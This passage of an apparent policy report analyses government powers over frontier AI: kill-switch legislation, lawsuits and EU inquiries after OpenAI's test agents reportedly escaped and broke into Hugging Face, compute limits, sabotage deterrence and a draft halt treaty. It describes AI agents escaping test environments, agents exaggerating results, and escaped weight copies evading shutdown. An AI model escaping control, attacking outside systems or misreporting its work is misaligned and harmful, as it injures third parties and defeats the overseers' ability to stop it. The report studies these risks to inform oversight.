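4. The developer preserves the weights and records, warns users as far as practicable and confirms that it has complied. The department then checks.
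5. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the D.C. Circuit. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Anthropic order and the Hugging Face attack. The bill's range of responses is a clear improvement on June, when officials had no option between a voluntary request and an export ban. Defying an order under the bill could cost $20 million a day.

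As drafted, though, it might not have covered the attack. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The developer must also offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which OpenAI did not do with the research prototype. The government could argue that a break-in at another company is no longer part of a test, and that the attack also involved GPT-5.6, a commercial model. A court might agree, but Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

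In other respects the bill is very broad. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover an agent that exaggerates its results to please a user. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something so minor, but developers would still have to guess which cases to report.

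#### Where a switch works

Shutting down a model on its developer's servers is technically simple. Staff stop the programs that run it and block access to the weights. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers this way in June. A shutdown mainly requires that someone is authorised to order it at any hour and that the agents cannot interfere with the controls.

An order to the developer has no effect on copies of the weights held elsewhere, and whoever holds a copy can remove a trained stop command like any other safeguard. The government has to find each copy and deal with whoever controls the machine it is on. This is difficult but may be possible for the largest models, because they need so many advanced chips that an escaped copy would probably be in a data centre, where the operator could look for unexplained chip use. Copies of small models are harder to find because they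 could be almost anywhere.

#### Could the switch do more harm than the AI?

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* objects that a kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. There are good reasons to worry. A hacker or a disloyal employee who gained control of the switch could disable thousands of businesses at once, and so could a false alarm. The potential damage will grow as more hospitals and banks depend on a few models. A president could also use the power to punish a company, which is a realistic fear after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

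The hacking risk is the easiest to address. Developers can already turn off their models, and the bill lets the government order a shutdown but not carry one out itself. Developers should remain the ones who carry out shutdowns. If their staff confirm that each order is genuine before acting on it, an intruder who breaches the department could not shut anything down directly.

The danger of a sudden outage is harder to remove. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup or an earlier model. Making such a transfer mandatory whenever there is time would be safer.

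Protection against abuse is the bill's weakest part. The company first appeals to the official who issued the order, the court has no deadline, and the order has no expiry date. Rasser's temporary orders, which lapse unless independently validated, would also work well here.

### Who pays, and who investigates

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack. Boone reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a "public nuisance" by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI answers that he has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

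Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The alerts and discoveries between May and July support that, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws the same lesson from the company's own report. The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance normally interferes with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air, while the known harm in July fell on a few companies. California's courts have read the idea broadly, making paint companies pay to remove lead from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid sales. The deception claim is more conventional and may be stronger.

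Other states want information before deciding what to do. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 that has demanded answers from OpenAI. Criminal charges look unlikely because no employee seems to have intended the break-in.

Lawsuits can compensate victims, but they may also discourage companies from being frank. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", an admission a plaintiff could use in court. OpenAI also chose which dates METR would examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

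Aviation has a partial solution. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence after a crash. The law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, but victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar board for AI would need access to more than documents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

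#### Europe's inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission is asking whether the AI Act already covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

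The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

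The Commission has better arguments. GPT-5.6 was already on sale by 8 July, so tests on it were not clearly "prior to" its sale. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, an argument that rests on the company's general duties rather than on the test. Apollo Research goes further, arguing that the Act can apply once a company puts a system into use internally, even if it never sells it. None of these arguments works well for a prototype that a company is only testing, and OpenAI says such a prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

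The AI Act, SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act all make some allowance for testing, which is when the 2026 escapes happened. Developers should look for dangerous behaviour before release, and they need room to provoke it. But the law on chemical spills still applies when the leak comes from a company's laboratory. Legislators could keep the exemption for tests that affect nobody else and end it as soon as an agent reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

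## Keeping the ability to slow or halt development

An emergency shutdown deals with one model that has already gone wrong. It helps much less if the fault lies in how every leading company builds its models, because another company could finish a similar system within weeks. A government that fears such a shared fault needs a way to slow or stop the development of more capable models everywhere, possibly for years.

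### Why build the means before deciding to use them

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes a "halt" from an "off switch". A halt is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers have good reason to think that progress can resume without a catastrophe. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that makes a halt possible. MIRI's governance team wants both because it expects superintelligence built soon to cause human extinction, and it thinks the research needed to end a halt safely could take decades.

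A government that rejects that forecast may still want the ability to halt AI development. Suppose it waits for strong evidence of danger, then takes two years to pass laws, find the chips and negotiate with other countries. Fist and colleagues, writing for the think tank IFP, report that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, models would handle tasks about 11 times as long by the time the government could halt development. If it had prepared and needed only three months, the tasks would be about a third longer.

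MIRI's team rated the risks of four courses that governments might take:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American state project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

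These ratings are judgements by people who already favoured a halt. The low rating for war risk in the first row is especially doubtful, because it assumes that the great powers would agree on a halt and could enforce it on everyone else without fighting. The team concedes that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI.

The ability to halt AI development creates risks, some of them even if it is never used. Companies may rush to finish large training runs before the limits start. During a long halt, chips and unpublished ideas can pile up, so development jumps ahead when the halt ends. Officials could also abuse the power against a company they dislike, as they could with the power to order an emergency shutdown. A government can reduce these risks by starting with monitoring, which is useful anyway, and by writing down in advance the conditions under which it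 may stop training.

### What an off switch needs

**Knowing where the chips are.** Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, though governments can easily lose track of them. The United States tracks exported chips more closely than those at home, where the duty to report large clusters ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. The EU could build on its energy efficiency rules, which since 2024 have required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to power about 400 Nvidia H100s, to report their energy use every year. The reports don't include the number of AI chips, but legislators could add that requirement. A country without leading developers could also keep a register of AI chips, and would need one to take part in any international agreement.

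**Legal power to limit training.** Most AI laws apply when a company releases a model. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but that power doesn't clearly let it stop the company from training a stronger one for its own use. If the danger comes from AI that does AI research inside the company, a regulator that can act only on releases would act too late.

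**Agreed triggers.** People disagree about whether automated research will speed up AI. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while in a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models improved faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. When Anthropic urged the leading labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, critics doubted that AI was about to start improving itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

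A trigger lets the two camps agree on a limit before anyone knows who is right. People who doubt that automated research will change much lose little by accepting a limit that starts only if it does. For example, the limit might start when agents can complete 90% of the research tasks that take a person a week, or when models improve twice as fast as they did over the previous two years. An outside party should measure this, since a developer close to the limit would have a reason to choose harder tests.

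Companies could respond by moving chips and staff to safer work, as Fist and colleagues propose. With that change alone, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. A halt would be the last resort if moving chips and staff failed.

A strategy should also fund research, because a delay is worth little if nobody uses it to learn how to control advanced systems. Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with £15 million, a tiny fraction of what technology companies spend on data centres. Researchers also need to work out how one country can check another's computing without learning its secrets. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to develop such methods together, partly by building a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify. This would take years, so it makes sense to start before verification is needed.

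### What domestic law could do

#### Agreements among companies

Rival companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime for competitors to agree to restrict output. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A promise to the government, such as the September accord, doesn't by itself protect companies that also coordinate with each other.

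Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers protection. It works like this:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
2. The government invites companies to work out a voluntary agreement. Federal officials attend the meetings and keep a record.
3. The attorney general consults the head of the Federal Trade Commission, then certifies that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
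4. A company that someone sues under federal or state antitrust law can use the agreement as a defence. It has to prove that it acted within the agreement, and the defence fails if its real purpose was to break antitrust law.
5. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

Shipping companies have long had agreements of this kind to supply the armed forces in a war, and the government made another in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Unlike the Act's power to demand information, section 708 has no expiry date, so it would remain in force if Congress missed the December deadline.

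Officials could open talks under section 708 today. The legal basis looks good for sharing test results, warning each other about dangerous behaviour and adopting the same security rules, all of which help protect critical infrastructure. The basis is weaker for a joint limit on training, because Congress designed the Act mainly to increase supply and a slowdown would restrict it. The government would have to argue that the danger to national defence comes from the product itself. Even a valid agreement would bind only the companies that joined, and it would not protect them from European competition law.

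#### Limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act would let the government impose a slowdown on companies that refuse to agree to one. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require a developer to set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on development inputs such as compute. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work, which they conclude would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

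A limit on compute is easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. An inspector can count chips and hours, but a developer often doesn't know how capable a model will be until after training. If a model turned out 50% better than the limit allowed, CAISI would have to decide whether the company could use it, retrain it or lock it away, so the final bill should include a rule for such cases.

The SAFE AI Act is not yet law, so it gives officials no power today. When the sponsors published their outline in November, they were still asking for comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The bill's 18-month delay would probably apply to the growth limits, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, the limits would begin around the end of 2028. Some company leaders expect to have automated their research before then.

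California may act sooner. SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in early December, would take effect on 1 April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), it covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. It would cap the share of their compute that goes to research. After each change to a model's weights, the company would also have to wait before using the model to automate research, though it could sell access to the model in the meantime.

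The waiting period is the more promising idea. If a company must wait three months before using each model to help build its successor, it can't go through ten generations in one year, however fast its agents work. The cap is weaker because it limits a percentage, so a company that doubled its chips could double its research and stay within the law. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and openly hope the bill will slow AI down, so opponents may reasonably expect larger costs than Lifland's group does.

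Some of the companies also want limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, but he proposes a federal law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic would lose a lot of money in a halt, which may influence his view. But a binding speed limit would also restrict Anthropic, so his support for one is harder to attribute to self-interest.

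#### Conditions on large data centres

The federal government does not need a new statute to set conditions for companies that lease its land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered companies developing AI on federal sites to evaluate their models' implications for national security. President Trump revoked the order that July. The Energy Department could put its own conditions into leases for the four sites it has chosen for data centres. It might require tenants to keep records of chip use, give inspectors access and be able to stop a training run within an hour of a lawful order.

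This could start almost at once, but only on federal land. A company that disliked the conditions could build elsewhere, so the benefits of the site's power supply and faster permits have to outweigh the burden of the conditions. Federal officials would need a new law to do the same on private land. States and local governments could use zoning rules to ask for notice of very large clusters, though a county planning office can't judge whether a training run is dangerous.

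A complete ban on AI data centres is the least targeted way to slow or halt development. IFP warns that voters may demand something like it if the risks become real and the government has prepared nothing better. A ban would slow AI research, but it would also take computing power away from hospitals, scientists and the people trying to make AI safe.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Domestic limits don't bind a foreign rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that fear could. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", and it works in four steps:

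1. A state starts a project that could give it lasting dominance over the others.
2. Its rivals expect to lose if the project succeeds, and also if the resulting AI escapes control, so they have every reason to stop it.
3. They begin with spying and quiet interference, such as corrupting a training run. If that fails, they can attack the data centre or its power supply, first with computers and eventually with missiles.
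4. The first state foresees all this and holds back.

The threat is reliable only if rivals can see the project, can stop it and know when to act. Each of these is doubtful.

Satellite images show large data centres, and spies can learn more. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American lab, the Chinese government already knows a lot about those labs' work. But their evidence doesn't show whether the United States knows as much about AI development in China. Satellite images can't show what a data centre is computing, and a better training method may be known only to the people who use it.

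Deterrence also conflicts with security. MIRI's agenda points out that a lab would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, yet open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage its work. A developer that reached the highest security level on RAND's scale would make the threat of sabotage much less credible. Supporters can answer that states could deliberately let each other observe their labs. That would help, but it would already be a form of inspection by agreement.

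Past sabotage has mostly caused delays. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran had replaced them within about a year. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can restart from a saved copy. Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but a large developer has several, and an attack on American or Chinese soil could start a war. Defenders of sabotage can reply that delays are enough, because a crash programme is a poor investment for a state that expects to be delayed repeatedly.

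Setting the line is the hardest part, since Mazarr may be right that no clear threshold will appear. The share of assigned research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help doubled between March and October 2026, but that increase doesn't show when a rival should attack. Governments could choose a line, such as AI research with no people involved, but a rival would then need to observe how a foreign company organises its staff and agents, which is much harder than observing a building.

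A state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, whereas a nuclear-armed state can wait until it is attacked and then strike back. The state relying on sabotage therefore has less time to make sure the threat is real, and a false alarm could lead it to attack a project that was years from dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frightened rivals may attack anyway, which is a strong reason to negotiate. But sabotage is still not a dependable way to control the pace of AI, because neither side can test whether the threat of sabotage works until it fails.

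### A draft agreement to stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, replace the threat with a written rule and inspectors. They also work at MIRI, and their draft is among the most detailed plans for a halt. Its main provisions are:

- **Government.** The United States and China lead a coalition through a small council, which can admit other powers. They try to bring in every country.
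- **Limits on training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- **Limits on research.** Members prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
- **Verification.** Governments find existing chips through purchase records, power use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, and follow new ones from the factory. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.
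- **Enforcement.** Countries that refuse to join or that cheat face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members disrupt the forbidden project.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

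The 16-chip rule fits these limits well. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone breaking the rules could therefore hide a small experiment in an office, but not a forbidden training run, unless they connected chips across many hidden offices.

Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking and allow more uses with fewer visits.

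Cold War rivals accepted something similar. For 13 years under their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. But a right to inspect can go unused. Since 1997, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member country, and as of 2025 none had done so.

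The research limits are the weakest part, but without them the training limit would slowly lose its effect. If better methods tripled every year what a developer could get from the same compute, a run at the limit in four years would match one 81 times as large today. Research limits are hard to enforce because a few people with a whiteboard can come up with a better method, and interviews and whistleblowers won't uncover every case. A democratic government would also struggle to ban the publication of mathematics.

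Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They see no political will for it yet, so they add a staged version that begins with smaller steps.

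Other countries have more influence over a halt than over most questions about AI, especially the Netherlands and Taiwan, because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Any country that hosts large data centres could invite inspectors to test verification methods there. IFP also suggests that countries with AI institutes develop these methods together, which even a small institute could help with.

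### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are much closer to agreeing on a telephone line than on a treaty. They held talks on AI shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, though officials had also met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In public, the leaders sounded far apart. Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

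The written accounts are more positive. In China's account, Xi told Trump that they can continue the dialogue and together prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The American fact sheet announces a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with another meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

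The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China repeated that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks, so neither side can hold the other to it.

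The incident channel is the most useful result so far, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents it covers or what each side must report. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing could easily have taken it for an American attack. A quick call might have prevented retaliation, but only if OpenAI had already told Washington. In the actual incident, OpenAI took more than a week to realise its agents were responsible. The two governments should therefore agree on a short list of events to report, such as an agent entering systems in the other country, and require their own companies to report those events within hours.

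Neither government has published a commitment to slow down. IFP proposes using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would be a modest start that wouldn't require either side to trust the other or give up anything yet.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

If the United States stopped alone for long, rivals would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might do so about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he wants export controls to continue alongside talks with China.

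Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This is probably true to some extent, given how much Anthropic says Chinese developers have copied from Claude. But a company can imitate the leader until it catches up and then continue with its own research, so the argument supports a short American slowdown much better than a long one. A country that is six months ahead can slow down for part of that time to work on safety without losing its lead, but it can't do so for years.

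A longer slowdown has to be mutual, and each side must be able to catch the other cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 6 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. A country that secretly races while the other slows gets 8, but if inspectors catch it, both go back to racing and it gets 2. If the probability of getting caught is d, cheating earns 8 − 6d points on average. That is less than 6 whenever d is above one third, so in this example even mediocre inspections would deter cheating.

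If winning in secret were worth 20 instead of 8, inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheats. People most convinced that superintelligence brings permanent dominance are therefore right to demand very strict verification. But if both governments came to believe that nobody could control such a system, neither would expect to gain by building one in secret.

Nobody knows what share of violations inspectors would catch today. The two countries could find out by having teams try to hide a training run in a few data centres while inspectors look for it. This would cost a small fraction of what either a race or a halt would.

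## Choosing legal powers that will hold and the bodies to use them

A government can't send inspectors into a data centre or suspend a model unless the law allows it, and acting before checking the law can be expensive. By the time the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, the government had collected more than $200 billion from importers. In July it was still working out the refunds, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

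Six questions help to show in advance whether a power suits a task:

1. What has to happen before the government can use it?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. How fast does it work?
4. How long does it last?
5. Who can review its use?
6. Does it reach model weights that people have already downloaded?

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | Speed | Duration | Review | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
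| Defense Production Act | A need of national defence, broadly defined | US companies | Days to weeks | Most powers end on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them | Courts | Out of reach |
| Export controls | A controlled item goes abroad or to a foreign person | Exporters and later holders of the item | A day, by letter | No fixed end | Courts, on narrow grounds | Mostly exempt |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | People dealing with foreigners or their property | Days | One year, renewable by the president | Courts; Congress can end the emergency | Probably exempt |
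| Purchasing and funding conditions | A company wants public money | Suppliers, grantees and often subcontractors | Days to months | As long as the contract or grant | Courts | Only suppliers' own use |
| Consumer protection | An unfair or deceptive practice | Companies selling to the public | Often years | Often 20 years for a federal settlement | Courts, from the start | The publisher, not the copies |
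| New US statute | Whatever Congress chooses | Anyone under US law | Months or years to pass | Until repeal or a set expiry date | Courts | Only before publication |
| EU AI Act | A serious risk or breach involving a general-purpose model | Developers selling in the EU, wherever they are | Weeks to months | No fixed end | EU Court of Justice | The developer's own copy |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | An urgent emergency that existing law can't handle | Anyone in the UK | Hours | 30 days, or seven without Parliament's approval | Parliament and courts | Use in the UK, but hard to enforce |

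Most of the fast American powers require some condition besides danger, such as a foreign customer, a foreign threat or a government contract. If an American criminal used an American model to attack an American hospital, no fast power would clearly let the government suspend the model. The British Act doesn't have this gap, because it covers emergencies whatever their cause.

Powers that can be used quickly also tend to face weaker review. The Commerce Department can send an export letter in a day partly because the 2018 export law exempts such letters from the usual public comment and most ordinary court review. A company can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

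### A 2024 forecast and what happened

The fullest survey of the American options is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from 2024. It asks whether existing law could let the government track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. Its short answer is no, but it ranks the laws that could do part of the job. These were its top five:

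| Authority | Forecast in 2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reasonably likely to see further use | Biden's reporting duty ended; the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act but didn't use it |
| Export controls | New uses likely soon | A letter took two models off the market; a new rule covered chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Emergency powers | IEEPA already in use for checks on cloud customers; section 606(c) unlikely | Neither became a main tool for controlling AI models |
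| Funding and contract conditions | Reasonably likely | Heavy use, including against a developer's limits on military use |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unlikely to license models, somewhat likely to help track them | It studied companion chatbots; state attorneys general brought the main lawsuits |

Further down, the survey places foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and laws on biological and chemical weapons.

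The forecasts in the Institute for Law & AI's survey were good, though export controls turned out to matter more than the Defense Production Act. The institute also expected contract conditions to promote safety, but the best-known condition of 2026 did nearly the opposite. A high rank in the survey means only that a power could be useful, because the institute deliberately didn't estimate the chances of winning in court.

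One untested idea from the survey relies on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. In theory, the government could use it to reserve AI chips for companies that met its safety requirements. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used Title I to get more masks and ventilators, not to restrict a product.

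### What courts will read into an old law

IEEPA, the 1977 emergency law behind the tariffs, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. Once the president declares an emergency, he can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. Trump argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Act lists nine kinds of action without mentioning tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them.

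Only three of the six justices who rejected the tariffs relied on the major questions doctrine, so it was less central to the decision than Rasser suggested. Those three wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. Ronald Levin, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review, thinks the doctrine may matter less in future, but a government relying on a weak statute could still lose on an ordinary reading. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

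IEEPA still works well for cutting off a particular foreign company, such as one that resells stolen access to American models. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could also use it to make American labs pass safety tests before selling subscriptions abroad. The Act mentions licences, so its text supports this use better than it supported tariffs. But the requirement would protect only against foreign customers, and a court might doubt that a danger created in California comes from abroad.

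The Act also exempts "information" and "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, partly because of this exemption. Published weights and a chatbot's answers might both qualify. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion LegalTech made this argument against the June export order. The argument was weak there because the order relied on a different statute, which lacks the exemption, but it could defeat a similar order under IEEPA.

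Lawyers disagree more about the Defense Production Act. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) finds no clear basis in the Act for making a company submit a model for testing. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the main objections to Biden's reporting duty were legally dubious, though it found indefinite reporting unusual. Both views can be right, because submitting a report is very different from handing over a model. The government's best reply to Ball and Frazier is that section 705 also allows inspections of a company's property, which could include a model on its servers. A judge would still ask why nobody had used the section this way in more than 70 years.

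Ball and Frazier suggest a way to avoid relying on a power to compel testing. CAISI would test a model by consent two or three weeks before release. If it found a serious danger to computer networks, officials could decide that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". That decision would make money available from a federal fund for cyber response, and CISA could then help states and companies before the release. The power to spend this money is much clearer than any power to compel testing, but it wouldn't let the government stop the release.

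### Free speech and fair procedure

Even a clear statute must comply with the First Amendment. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program, and courts treated his source code as speech because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect similar protection for the algorithms that train AI models, but much less for the weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody can read.

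The counterargument is that language models exist to produce language, so a rule about their weights also affects what people can write and read with them. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on this, so Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. Under that assumption, a licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a requirement that the government justify refusing a licence. A mandatory scheme with standards as secret as those of the 2026 voluntary framework would immediately fail to meet these requirements.

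Some safety rules would face a stricter test because they depend on the content of a model's answers. The government would have to show that such a rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups legal training, even for peaceful purposes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. By that standard, a narrow rule against helping people make biological weapons would probably survive. Some judges might find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative to justify a rule.

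Making AI research secret would be harder still. The government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher see no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. That is a serious obstacle to the research bans in the draft treaty Scher wrote with other MIRI researchers.

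Due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, applies when the government takes away something a company is entitled to. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to say exactly when a developer gains that entitlement. A company may lose millions of customers if the government withdraws its approved model, while an unsuccessful applicant loses only the chance of a licence. Withdrawal therefore calls for notice, evidence and a chance to respond. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic these protections.

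### Order, regulation or statute

TikTok's later history shows that a statute can hold up in court where an emergency order failed. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, even though it assumed that the law affected free speech. Trump then put off enforcing it for months while he arranged a sale, so even a sound statute depends on a president willing to enforce it.

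A regulation is harder to cancel than an executive order, so companies have a reason to invest in complying with it. But Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. Congress could put the main duties in a statute and let an agency adjust the details quickly. For example, the statute could set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and let the agency raise or lower it by up to a factor of ten after a 30-day comment period.

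Governments can combine executive orders, regulations and statutes. An order is enough to change how agencies buy and use AI, and a regulation works where an existing law clearly applies, as export law does to chips. A government needs a statute to force a company to submit a model or stop training one.

### Federal law against state law

An executive order can't cancel state laws either. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but those laws stay in force unless a judge or Congress overrides them.

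The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would override some state laws for three years. States couldn't enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still apply general laws, allow ordinary lawsuits and regulate models already in use. State attorneys general could also choose to receive safety reports and help enforce the federal rules.

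The draft leaves the boundary between development and use unclear. It counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it "available for use", but doesn't specify whether this includes use by the company's own staff. A court might therefore have to decide whether California could still demand summaries of the risks from internal use. California's proposed cap on research compute would almost certainly be void.

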